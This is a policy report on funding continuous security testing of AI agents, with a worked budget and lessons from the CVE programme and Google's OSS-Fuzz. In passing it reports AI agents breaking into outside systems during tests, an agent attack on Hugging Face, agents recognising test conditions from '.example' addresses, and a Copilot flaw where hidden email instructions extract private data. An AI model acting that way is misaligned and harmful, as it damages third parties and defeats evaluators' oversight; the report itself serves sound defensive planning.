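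The imitation clinic could cause the same trouble if an invented hospital's email address belonged to someone. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".example" so that nobody can own one, but an agent may realise from such an address that it is being tested. Staff who want realistic addresses have to check that nobody owns them and block outgoing traffic. They can block traffic from their own machines, but when an agent runs on its developer's servers, only the developer can do so.

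AISI is now tightening controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a run. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also called for real-time oversight. If an AI monitor cost ten cents a run, monitoring 600,000 runs a month would cost $720,000 a year.

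Investigating incidents afterwards can be expensive too. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases where its models had broken into outside systems. It found three, and then a fourth in a batch the search had missed. The nonprofit evaluator METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR (2026) accepted no payment from OpenAI but estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, excluding the investigators' time.

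### A worked budget

Every input in this budget is an assumption:

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25 people at $250,000 each, including overheads | $6.25 million |
| Prizes | Four rounds at $300,000 each | $1.2 million |
| Test runs | 30 agents × 200 scenarios × 100 attempts × 12 months, at $0.50 a run | $3.6 million |
| Containment and disclosure | A lump sum | $1 million |
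| **Total** | | **$12.05 million** |

The prize rounds are the size of Gray Swan's contest in autumn 2026. The 25 staff could be eight people who build and maintain the imitation workplaces, six who develop attacks, five who check results, three who deal with developers and publish, and three who handle security and management. Each builder would look after about four agents, which seems manageable but not generous.

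The containment figure looks low. A single investigation as large as METR's would use up two-fifths of it, and the monitoring described above would cost more than the remainder. A programme would be wise to hold a reserve, partly to compensate outsiders for their time.

The $12 million total comes to about $400,000 for each agent. For comparison, *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a basic audit of an AI company, lasting a few weeks to a few months, could cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit involves different work, including reading a company's private documents, so the comparison shows only that the total is a believable order of magnitude.

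The price of a run is the assumption that matters most. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word. *TraceBench* (2026) lists prices for four models. At those prices, a run with 70,000 tokens read and 6,000 written, with no discount for repeated text, would cost 50 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, 53 cents with GPT-5.5, 21 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than 3 cents with MiniMax M2.7. So the assumed $0.50 is reasonable for a short task such as summarising emails.

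Longer tasks cost far more. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 agent runs in coding, web browsing, science and customer service for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. The programming tasks in *Video2World* (2026) cost about $9,700 for 1,998 runs, or $4.85 each. These are tests of ability rather than attacks, but an attacker may also strike in the middle of a long job. Here is the budget again with those prices, leaving everything else unchanged:

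| Price of a run | Basis | Test runs, per year | Whole programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Assumption | $3.6 million | $12.1 million |
| $1.84 | Kapoor and Stroebl | $13.2 million | $21.7 million |
| $4.85 | *Video2World* | $34.9 million | $43.4 million |
| $5.00 | Assumption | $36.0 million | $44.5 million |

Above about $1.17 a run, the programme spends more on using the models than on everything else put together.

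At $5 a run, the programme might not be worth having. In the invented example of eight developers, testing brought $42 million a year in benefits, including the harm it prevented to outsiders. That would easily justify a programme costing $12 million, but not one costing $44 million.

Staff could cut the cost by running each scenario ten times a month for eight months of the year and the full 100 times a month for the other four. At $5 a run, the whole programme would cost about $23 million. But ten runs have only a 26% chance of revealing an attack that works 3% of the time, so a new weakness could go unnoticed for a couple of months. A large product update would be a good reason to bring the next full test forward.

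Runs can also be shorter. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts whether an agent will succeed at a task and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three benchmarks, the method saved a substantial share of the steps and left the agents' rankings largely unchanged. It may work less well for security tests, because an agent can behave safely for 40 steps and leak a patient's record on the 41st.

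### Steady costs and growing costs

Salaries and containment come to $7.25 million a year in the first budget, and the programme must pay most of that however many tests it runs. If funding stopped for three months, the people who understood the imitation workplaces might leave, and the imitations would become outdated as the products changed. Prizes are easier to adjust, since the organisers can postpone a round or offer less.

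The cost of runs grows with the number of agents, the number of attempts and the price of the models. Some staff costs also grow, but in larger steps. If the programme expanded from 30 agents to 60 and hired eight more builders, it would cost $17.65 million a year at $0.50 a run. This is less than double the cost of testing 30 agents, because the programme would not need a second set of managers or twice as many contests.

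In-kind support (computing power, staff time or model access instead of money) could remove much of the growing part of the cost. If developers gave free access to all 30 agents, the programme would save 30% of its budget at $0.50 a run and 81% at $5. Developers could also raise their rate limits, warn testers about updates and supply versions of their agents with no connection to the outside world, all of which would save staff time. But the programme would still need cash for salaries, prizes and most of its containment work.

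The programme would also need to buy some ordinary accounts, because the version a developer gives to testers may differ from the one customers use. Making a tenth of the runs through paid accounts would cost $360,000 a year at $0.50 a run. Developers can also withdraw free access, which gives them some influence over the programme. If one did, the programme would have to pay up to $120,000 a year to keep testing that developer's agent at $0.50 a run, or up to $1.2 million at $5.

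## What does the CVE programme show about relying on one government?

A testing programme has to pay its staff every year, and a national government is one of the few funders that could promise that money. Computer security has depended on US government funding for more than 25 years. The government funds the people who run Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known flaw in a software or hardware product its own number.

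CVE-2024-43573, for instance, is a bug in Microsoft Windows. The number lets people check that they are talking about the same flaw. A hospital might receive differently worded warnings from Microsoft, a government agency and the maker of its antivirus software. If all three carry the same number, the hospital knows it has only one flaw to fix.

Anyone can use the CVE list for free. The US Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds it and calls free access the programme's core principle. CISA is a different body from CAISI.

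### Who does the work and who pays

CISA pays MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to run the central list and the software behind it. Hundreds of other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, assign the numbers at their own expense. Many are software companies that number flaws in their own products. A volunteer board of 21 members and three liaisons sets the programme's direction, as Tod Beardsley, a board member who used to work at CISA, explains in a post for the security company runZero (2026).

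Suppose a researcher finds that a program for managing clinic appointments lets any patient open any other patient's file. She reports this to the program's maker, a numbering authority. The maker's staff reproduce the flaw, reserve a CVE number for it and write a fix. On the day they release the fix, they publish a record in MITRE's central list that describes the flaw and the affected versions.

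Two US agencies can then add to the entry. CISA can note whether criminals are already using the flaw, and NIST can score its severity. Security software in each clinic checks the installed programs against the list and warns the clinic if any version is affected. If the maker had not been a numbering authority, the researcher could have asked another authority for a number.

The researcher gave her time, the maker paid its own engineers, and the clinics bought their own security software. American taxpayers paid for the central list and the additions to the record, but not for anyone to look for the flaw.

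According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), public spending records show that the project received about $40 million in 2024. That is more than three times the $12 million budget for testing 30 agents, but the contract also covered several related programmes, so CVE's own share was smaller.

The CVE list can grow very large because the programme shares the work with other people, who investigate the flaws. Organisations had published more than 67,000 new CVE records in 2026 by mid-September, and O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, gives a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. If the contract still cost $40 million, that would be about $417 a record, which would not pay for much investigation of each flaw.

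The drawback is that the people who write the records seldom need them themselves. A software maker saves a few minutes by leaving out a detail, and thousands of customers then have to work out whether the flaw affects them. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on standard names for software, told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable software identifier. Without one, a clinic's security software may fail to match the record to a program the clinic uses.

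### The near-lapse of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE board that the contract would expire the next day. MITRE said that existing records would stay online but that it would add no new ones. Matt Tait of the security company Corellium told KrebsOnSecurity that the list would soon fall out of date and that companies would have to follow many other sources of information about flaws.

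Late that night CISA extended the contract by 11 months. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* quotes an agency spokesperson calling the programme "invaluable". CISA could act within hours because the contract already included an option to extend it. Negotiating a new agreement would have taken much longer.

The programme came within a day of stopping even though CISA, the agency that paid for it, said it was a priority. CISA was facing deep cuts at the time and had already ended several contracts. Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, wanted a smaller agency, and Republicans had accused CISA of helping to censor conservative views through its work on disinformation. It is unclear whether any of this caused the delay. But the programme, which lists software bugs, shared a budget with work that many politicians disliked, so a dispute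 unrelated to bugs could have harmed it.

Several people close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that this was not the first time its budget had been uncertain until the last minute.

Some board members had already decided to look for other funding. A few hours before CISA announced the extension, they launched the CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to take over the programme. They cited long-standing worries about "a globally relied-upon resource being tied to a single government sponsor". The foundation's website was less than a day old, and it had not said where its money would come from. According to Beardsley's account from July 2026, MITRE still runs the programme and CISA still pays for it, so the foundation has replaced neither.

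The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, soon after the near-lapse. A 2022 EU directive had already required ENISA to build one. The database gives flaws its own numbers, but CVE records are one of its main sources, so it could only partly replace CVE if the programme stopped.

### What changed in 2026

CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract so that it no longer had a looming expiry date. CVE appears to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to sources cited in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026), a report for CSO Online. This change should make it harder for an official looking for savings elsewhere to cancel the programme.

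The report relies on unnamed sources, though, and Beardsley wrote a few months later that CISA pays for CVE year by year. Both accounts could be right, because CISA can protect CVE's funding within its own budget, but Congress still decides how much money the agency receives.

Some members of Congress wanted firmer protection. In June, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported a plan to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year since 1961, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides introduced the CVE proposal, which would make four main changes:

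- **Control.** CISA would become the programme's legal operator. At present it is the sponsor, and MITRE runs the programme under contract.
- **The board.** A new board would have at most 15 members, including officials from CISA and NIST. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members, who could include foreign officials, but could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty.
- **Money.** Funds for CVE could remain available until the programme had spent them, and CISA could accept voluntary contributions from other countries.
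- **Planning.** CISA and NIST would write a ten-year plan to modernise CVE and NIST's own database.

US agencies usually lose money they have not spent by the end of the financial year. The proposal would allow CVE to carry it over. If CVE carried over $10 million from a $40 million budget, it could keep running for three months while officials argued about a renewal. Congress would still have to provide the money.

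Beardsley likes much of the proposal, including more power for the board to insist on better records. But he doubts that a ten-year plan suits urgent problems such as the large number of flaws people now find with AI. CISA officials raised a related concern in August, when they warned against rules that would make the programme less able to adapt, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. The agency has an interest in keeping its freedom, but the objection is reasonable, because if Congress fixes a board's size and membership in law, changing them later may take another law.

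The proposal has made little progress. On 30 June the House voted down the rule that would have brought the defence bill and its amendments up for debate. The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes* reports that the House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212. Members could offer only amendments approved by the House Rules Committee. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* does not list the CVE proposal among the floor amendments, although its list skips number 43.

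The Senate's draft did not mention CVE either when Beardsley wrote about it, so the proposal has probably dropped out of both versions, though negotiators could still add it to the final bill. That bill was still unfinished on 2 November, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities were lobbying to include another cybersecurity measure. At that point, CISA's role in CVE still depended on its contract and budget.

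If Congress gave CVE a legal basis with an expiry date, that protection could lapse or become tied to unrelated disputes. Both have happened to the measure that the banks and utilities wanted, a 2015 act that shields companies from legal liability when they share information about cyberattacks. The act lapsed briefly in 2025, and Congress has since passed temporary extensions, the latest of which runs until 11 December 2026. Senator Rand Paul has vowed to block a longer renewal unless Congress also bans CISA from working against online disinformation, an issue with no direct connection to the act.

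In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records, covering the programme's governance, participation, data systems and record content. Alrich supported everything in the plan but said none of it would fix the missing software identifiers. Caitlin Condon, of the security company VulnCheck, told Starks that CISA could already measure many of the signs of success it proposed but does not publish the figures. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the plan is working.

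CISA is also losing its vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, one of the people who would have to carry out the plan. Cerkovnik was due to start a new job in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

### When the work grows faster than the budget

A programme can keep its funding and still fall behind. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which builds on the CVE list. Its analysts add information that security software needs, such as a severity score and a standard name for the affected product. In February 2024 NIST sharply slowed this work, and thousands of CVE records piled up without analysis.

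Starks reports that the number of CVE records submitted to the database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. AI has added to the rise by helping people find flaws faster. A team that could only just keep up in 2020 could have handled about 28% of the records in 2025 if its size and methods had stayed the same.

The same growth would harm agent testing in a less visible way. The worked budget pays for 100 attempts at each of 200 scenarios for 30 agents. If the number of agents grew by 263%, to about 109, and the budget for test runs stayed the same, staff could make only about 28 attempts at each scenario. Their chance of catching an attack that works 3% of the time would fall from 95% to 57%.

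NIST's backlog was easy to see because the records were missing their scores. An overstretched testing programme could still publish a score for every agent, and the scores might look better because staff had found fewer weaknesses. A funding agreement could guard against this by setting a minimum number of attempted attacks for each agent and tying the budget to the number of agents. Otherwise, staff should test fewer agents and say which ones they left out.

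### One sponsor or several

CISA argues that the programme should stay under its leadership. Andersen, in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, points out that the agency has sponsored CVE for more than a decade and describes the list as central to defending against attackers. One well-known sponsor also makes it easier for everyone to agree on one list. If three organisations each numbered the same flaw, the hospital with three warnings would again struggle to tell that they described the same problem.

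CISA also argues that, to avoid conflicts of interest, the programme needs a steward that is neutral between software companies and, as SecurityWeek reports, that it should not be privatised. A foundation that depended on Microsoft or Google might hesitate to demand better records from them. It might also start charging for the data if donations fell.

Supporters of a foundation can reply that its rules could guarantee free access and limit how much any one company gives. They can also point out that government money has conditions too. CISA holds only three of the 24 seats on the current board, counting the liaisons, but Beardsley thinks paying for everything already gives it outsized influence.

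The best argument for having several funders is that they are unlikely to all leave at once. Suppose ten funders each give $4 million a year, and each has a 10% chance of dropping out in any year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one leaves in a given year is 65%, so the foundation would often be looking for a replacement. But the chance of losing half or more of its $40 million in one year is only about 0.2%. If a single sponsor with the same chance of leaving gave the full amount, the foundation would have a 10% chance of losing all of it each year.

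These figures make the foundation look better than it should, because real funders influence one another. A bad year for the software industry could lead several to withdraw at once, and each company would be tempted to let the rest pay. The US government has also been more reliable than the example assumes. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told Starks that the agency had sustained the programme for more than 25 years "without fail". His statement leaves out how close the agency came to failing in 2025, but few new foundations could promise to match its record.

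Having ten funders would protect the programme only if none of them gave most of the money. If one government provided $36 million of the $40 million, its withdrawal would do almost as much damage as the loss of a sole funder.

Other countries' trust in the list is harder to measure. Beardsley worries that if CVE formally became a function of the US government, other countries might set up their own systems, and the world would return to having several numbers for one flaw. But he also points out that other countries cooperate happily with NASA and with NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Contributions from abroad might help, since a government that pays towards a shared list has a reason to keep using it, though it would probably want a say in how the programme is run.

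Whoever pays, a reserve would be cheap protection. Salaries and containment cost $7.25 million a year in the budget for agent testing, so a reserve covering six months of both would be about $3.6 million. It would let the programme keep its staff and maintain the test environments through a delay like the one in April 2025. A foundation can save that much, but a programme that depends on a US agency may be unable to unless Congress lets it carry money over from one year to the next.

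A reserve also protects a programme better than an official's assurance does. The Record reports that Butera, then acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division, told a security conference that CISA would "continue to fund" CVE, but his statement could not bind Congress or his successor.

### What would carry over to AI agents

CVE's division of labour would suit part of the work on agents. A small paid staff could maintain the list of products, set a standard way to describe an attack and publish the results. Outside researchers would submit attacks, and developers would reproduce them and fix the flaws at their own expense, as software makers do now. The staff could check a sample of the developers' findings and settle disputes, which would take less time than confirming every attack themselves.

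The CVE list already includes some weaknesses in AI products. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could let an attacker use hidden instructions in an email to obtain a company's private data. Customers can learn from the record that Microsoft found the flaw serious enough to report, but not whether the same email would have worked on a rival's assistant, because nobody has to test that before the record is published.

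Someone therefore has to pay for the search itself. The prizes and test runs in the worked budget cost $4.8 million a year, and CVE has no equivalent of either. As with a bug bounty, a lack of reports would not show that an agent was secure.

Leaving developers to report on their own products would also work less well for agents than for ordinary software. A company that fixes a program on its customers' computers has to tell them to install the update, so it gains little by keeping quiet about the flaw. A developer can usually fix an agent on its own servers without customers noticing. Microsoft published the Copilot flaw even though its customers had nothing to install, so some developers will report such flaws anyway. But Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, which suggests that many would not.

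The paid core, not developers, therefore has to choose which attacks to try and which results to publish. Developers can confirm that an attack works, because an outsider who disagrees can run it again. Charging them for each published weakness would make matters worse by rewarding them for reporting less. A reader of KrebsOnSecurity's article suggested a fee of this kind, which software companies would pay to the CVE Foundation for every CVE in their products, so that those with more flaws would pay more. At $417 a record, the fee would be small for a large company, but it would still discourage reporting.

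An interruption would also harm agent testing more than it would harm CVE. If CVE had stopped in April 2025, its old records would have remained correct, and a clinic could still have used them to find flaws from 2024 in its software. Security scores for agents go out of date much faster, so even a three-month gap in funding could leave buyers without current scores. A government that paid for agent testing would therefore have to commit money further ahead than the US has for CVE.

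## What does OSS-Fuzz show about relying on one company?

OSS-Fuzz is a free service that searches open-source software for bugs every day. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change, and much of it depends on a few volunteers, called maintainers. Google runs OSS-Fuzz with its own computers and staff. Unlike the CVE programme, which lists flaws that other people have found, OSS-Fuzz looks for flaws itself, repeats its tests as the software changes and publishes what it finds. This makes it the closest working model of continuous public testing.

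### How OSS-Fuzz finds a bug

Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly on strange or damaged data to see whether it fails. The *Fuzzing handbook* from CNCF, a foundation for cloud software, gives the example of generating random files and opening each one in a web browser. Even crude fuzzing works. In the early 1990s, researchers crashed more than 24% of 88 programs by feeding them random text, according to *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026).

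Modern fuzzers are less random. A fuzzer might start with a valid image file, change one small part of it and record which lines of code the program runs when opening it. If the program runs lines it hadn't run before, the fuzzer keeps the file and changes it further. After millions of rounds, the files reach parts of the program that purely random data would almost never reach.

Google's *Architecture* describes how the service works. A maintainer or an outside volunteer writes a fuzz target, a small test program that passes the fuzzer's data to the code under test. Google's machines build the latest version of the software, usually once a day, and a system called ClusterFuzz runs the fuzzers. When the software crashes, ClusterFuzz checks whether the bug is new, reduces the input to the smallest one that still causes the crash, and tests older versions to find when the bug appeared. It then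 sends the maintainers a private report.

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) follows one bug in binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. The bug entered the code between 17 and 19 December 2019. ClusterFuzz reported it on 10 January 2020, and a day later it reran the crashing input and confirmed that the crash was gone. The report became public on 10 February.

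A bug report becomes public after 90 days even if nobody has fixed the bug. Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* allow up to 14 more days when the maintainers have already scheduled a fix. The deadline puts pressure on volunteers, but it stops Google or a project from keeping a serious flaw secret indefinitely.

### Ten years of results

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016. Five months later it had 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them possible security vulnerabilities, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). By May 2025, the date of the latest official totals, it had helped people find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page. Kato and colleagues counted 1,320 projects in August 2025.

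The results also give good evidence that testing should continue after the first few rounds. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.12 million test sessions in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects. The share of sessions that found one fell below 5% by the 26th session and then settled at about 2.2%. At that rate, a project with one session a day would still have about eight sessions a year that found a bug. A contest that closed after a month would have missed these later bugs.

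Earlier testing does not remove the need for continuous testing. Many people had fuzzed and audited the image programs ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick before Alex Gaynor and Paul Kehrer added them to OSS-Fuzz. The service found security problems within hours and went on to find more than 425, according to Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*.

OSS-Fuzz's speed is harder to judge. Ding and Le Goues found that it took a median of five days to detect a newly introduced bug, and that maintainers took a median of 5.3 days to fix one. But Kato and colleagues cite a later study in which the median time from a bug's introduction to its fix was 324 days, although the fix took only about two days. The studies probably dated the bugs differently. ClusterFuzz can date a bug only by finding an older version that doesn't crash, so its records may contain little information about bugs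 that predate testing.

### What Google pays for

Google pays for the machines, the staff and some of the volunteers' work. In May 2017 it began offering projects $1,000 for joining OSS-Fuzz and up to $20,000 for an ideal set-up. Up to $5,000 of the larger reward was for efficient fuzz targets that reached more than 80% of a project's code. *A New Chapter for OSS-Fuzz* (Ruhstaller and Chang, 2018) repeated the offer and described it as help with the cost of setting up the tests properly.

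In 2023 Google raised its top reward for adding a project to OSS-Fuzz to $30,000. By then, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations*, it had paid over $600,000 to more than 65 contributors, or roughly $9,000 each. Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* also offer up to $1,000 for each 10% increase in the share of a project's code that the tests reach.

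Unlike a bug bounty, most of these rewards can go to people who build good tests even if the tests find nothing. A programme for AI agents could pay outsiders on the same terms to build and update imitation workplaces.

Google does not appear to have published OSS-Fuzz's computing costs, but we can estimate them roughly. In 2017 the service ran 10 trillion inputs a day. If one processor core runs 1,000 inputs a second and costs one cent an hour to rent, OSS-Fuzz would have needed about 116,000 cores, at a cost of about $10 million a year. Either assumption could be several times too high or too low, and OSS-Fuzz now has about 28 times as many projects as in 2017. Still, the estimate suggests that the rewards were a small part of the total cost.

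### Flaws that survive years of testing

In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub, the code-hosting company, found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which handles video and audio on many Linux computers. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 139 fuzzers.

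A project can also be well tested and still depend on something that nobody tests. Poppler, the software that displays PDFs on Ubuntu computers, had 16 fuzzers that reached about 60% of its code. But Ubuntu's document viewer also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older file format that OSS-Fuzz did not cover. A flaw in that library let an attacker take over a computer when its owner opened a malicious file. An AI agent could have the same problem if testers attacked its email tool thoroughly but not its calendar.

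Running a line of code doesn't prove that it is safe. GitHub gives the example of a web server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without a failure, although one particular number in a visitor's request would have crashed it. OpenSSL had a flaw that Google thinks was there for about two decades, even though the project was already being fuzzed. The Hacker News (2024) reports that Google found the flaw with fuzz targets written by AI, and that the existing human-written ones could not have reached it.

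Tests also get worse when people stop maintaining them. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) found that about 5% of fuzz targets lost more than five percentage points of coverage, the share of the code they reach, within six months of their last update. In one case that Shirai and colleagues describe, the encryption library Mbed TLS kept growing while its tests ran about the same number of lines, so the tested share shrank.

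Some fuzz targets are faulty from the start. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an audit of 586 fuzz targets, which led to 53 proposed fixes and exposed a 25-year-old flaw in OpenSSL.

OSS-Fuzz cannot test a project that fails to build. Kato and colleagues cite a finding that about 9.4% of OSS-Fuzz builds fail. GitHub reports that more than one project has gone untested for this reason, while its developers may feel "protected by Google". OSS-Fuzz publishes its build results and coverage reports, so anyone can check whether a project is being tested. A programme for agents should also publish its results and coverage, and list the tools and permissions it did not test beside each score. Otherwise buyers could wrongly assume that these were tested too.

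### Finding bugs faster than people can fix them

OSS-Fuzz helps maintainers but also adds to their work. Of the 23,907 bugs that Ding and Le Goues examined, 22% had no confirmed fix, and half of those had been open for more than 437 days. Reports also tended to arrive in bursts, which can overwhelm a small team.

Google acknowledged the problem in July 2026, when it began sending patches with some reports. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that finding more vulnerabilities adds to the burden on maintainers, who have to keep the fuzz targets working and write the fixes. OSS-Fuzz now passes the details of suitable bugs to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patch stops the crash without breaking anything else.

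The patches cover only memory-safety flaws in software written in C or C++. Projects can opt out, and Google doesn't send patches to projects that restrict AI-written code. During the trial period, Google engineers review each patch before sending it. The review is expensive, but it moves work from volunteers to the company that found the bug.

Other companies have had to choose who checks AI findings. In a pilot by GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

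Anthropic took a different approach in October 2026 with OSS Scanner, a free service in which its AI models search open-source code for flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months but had reviewed only about 6,000. At that pace, checking the rest would take almost two more years. Projects that join OSS Scanner therefore receive reports that no person has checked.

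Cornelißen (2026) argues in *OSS Scanner* that this solves a problem for Anthropic, and that whether it helps maintainers depends on how much time they have. The criticism is fair, but projects have to sign up, and Anthropic says on its *OSS Scanner* page that the service is for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws.

Developers with paid engineers would do most of the repairs to AI agents, so the work should be easier to manage. Confirming failures before reporting them would still need funding. If a testing programme sent developers thousands of unconfirmed failures, their engineers might start to ignore its reports, including the serious ones.

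### Why Google pays, and what happens if it stops

Google has its own reason to pay for OSS-Fuzz. Ruhstaller and Chang wrote that the company relies on open-source software in many of its products and internal projects. Free riding doesn't stop a public good from being funded when one user gains more than the whole cost. Suppose, for illustration, that OSS-Fuzz costs Google $10 million a year and saves it $15 million in repairs and security incidents. Google would then come out ahead even if every other company that benefited paid nothing.

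None of the eight developers in the earlier invented example gained enough to pay for the whole programme alone. A developer with most of the market might gain enough, but it would also have the most to lose from bad scores.

A payer like Google will also decide whether to keep paying based on its own benefit. If its savings from OSS-Fuzz fell to $8 million, it would have a financial reason to close the service, even if everyone else still gained $500 million a year. Google decides which projects to accept, mainly by how many people depend on them and how exposed they are to attack. A program that only a few dozen clinics use might never qualify, however much harm a flaw in it could do.

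The projects pay nothing and have no contract that obliges Google to continue. Under the reward rules, Google "can cancel the program at any time". Yet OSS-Fuzz has run for ten years and seems never to have had a public funding crisis like the one that almost stopped CVE in April 2025. A company that benefits from a service can fund it more reliably than a government agency whose budget depends on Congress, but outsiders get less warning if the company decides to stop.

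If Google withdrew, other people could rebuild much of the service. ClusterFuzz is open source, and companies can already run their own copies to test private code, which OSS-Fuzz does not accept. To qualify for a reward, projects have to keep their fuzz targets with their own code, so those tests would survive. A new operator would need computers and experienced staff. Anthropic's scanner would not be a direct replacement, because false alarms are more common among unchecked AI reports than among crashes that a machine has reproduced.

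A company that pays for agent testing should therefore publish the testing software and allow others to run it. Another payer could then take over without spending a year rebuilding the imitation workplaces. The programme would still need its own copy of the secret attacks, since a payer with the only copy could end the testing by withholding it.

### Why agents are harder to test this way

A computer can detect a crash by itself. Kilian and Ingram say that fuzzing has a near-zero false-positive rate, while AI systems that scan code often have a high one. An agent's failures are less obvious. If the clinic's agent emails a patient's record to an outside address, that could be a theft or an ordinary referral to a hospital. Someone has to write down what the agent was allowed to do, and an AI judge or a person then has to check its actions against those rules.

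A dollar pays for 360 million fuzzing inputs at the speed and rental price assumed above, but only two attacks on an agent at the worked budget's 50 cents a run. A programme for agents therefore has to choose its attacks more carefully than OSS-Fuzz, which can afford to try almost anything.

Agents also behave inconsistently, and OSS-Fuzz has had trouble with bugs that appear inconsistently. Ding and Le Goues classified 13% of the OSS-Fuzz bugs they studied as flaky, meaning that the same input did not reliably cause the failure. Maintainers had left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. Some of the flaky reports may not have been real bugs, and the reproducible bugs were easier to diagnose.

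An attack that works on an agent 3% of the time would count as flaky too, so a useful report would include full records of the successful runs. Checking a repair would also take longer, because testers would have to repeat the attack about 100 times, while ClusterFuzz can usually run the crashing input once. At 50 cents a run, that costs $50 for each repair, which is affordable for dozens of weaknesses but not for all 18,000 monthly breaks.

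Most agents are also closed products. OSS-Fuzz can track which lines of a program an input reaches and can rebuild last month's version to find when a bug appeared. Outside testers see only what an agent does, and they can run last month's version only if the developer has kept it and lets them use it. They can partly make up for this by testing often and saving complete records, so they can at least tell which month a weakness appeared.

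Google competes with few of the volunteer projects in OSS-Fuzz, but an AI developer that paid for public agent testing would be testing its direct competitors. Google already does something similar with Project Zero, a team of its security researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products as well as its own. Under the policy in Google Project Zero (2019), the team gives a product's maker 90 days before making a report public. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the report 30 days after the fix.

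A fixed deadline limits favouritism, and a rival can check whether a reported flaw is real. A developer that ranks agents could more easily slant the results without publishing anything false. For example, if its own agent resisted malicious web pages well but was weak against malicious email, it could choose 150 web scenarios and 50 email ones and beat a competitor with the opposite strengths. Competitors would also hesitate to give the developer early versions of their agents or details of their defences.

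A developer could avoid most of this by paying for computing power and letting an outside body choose the attacks, run them and publish the scores. The developer would receive the reports on its own agent on the same day its competitors received theirs.

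## Can foundations and public grant funds keep shared security work going?

Companies that won't fund a shared service alone may pay part of the cost through a foundation that pools and spends their money. Open-source software has relied on this arrangement for more than a decade, and a single bug prompted much of the spending on its security.

### Heartbleed and the money that followed

OpenSSL is an encryption library that protects traffic between browsers and websites. In 2014 it had a feature that let a computer check whether a connection was still open by sending the server a short message to repeat. The computer also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check that the length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the word plus whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords.

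Researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, on 7 April 2014. Volunteers wrote most of OpenSSL, and InternetNews' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) names a lack of money as one possible cause of the flaw. Seventeen days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for widely used but neglected software. Twelve technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed it from the start, and by the end of May it had raised $5.4 million. OpenSSL received enough to hire two full-time developers, according to domain-b's *Open SSL Project receives funding from the new Core Infrastructure Initiative* (2014).

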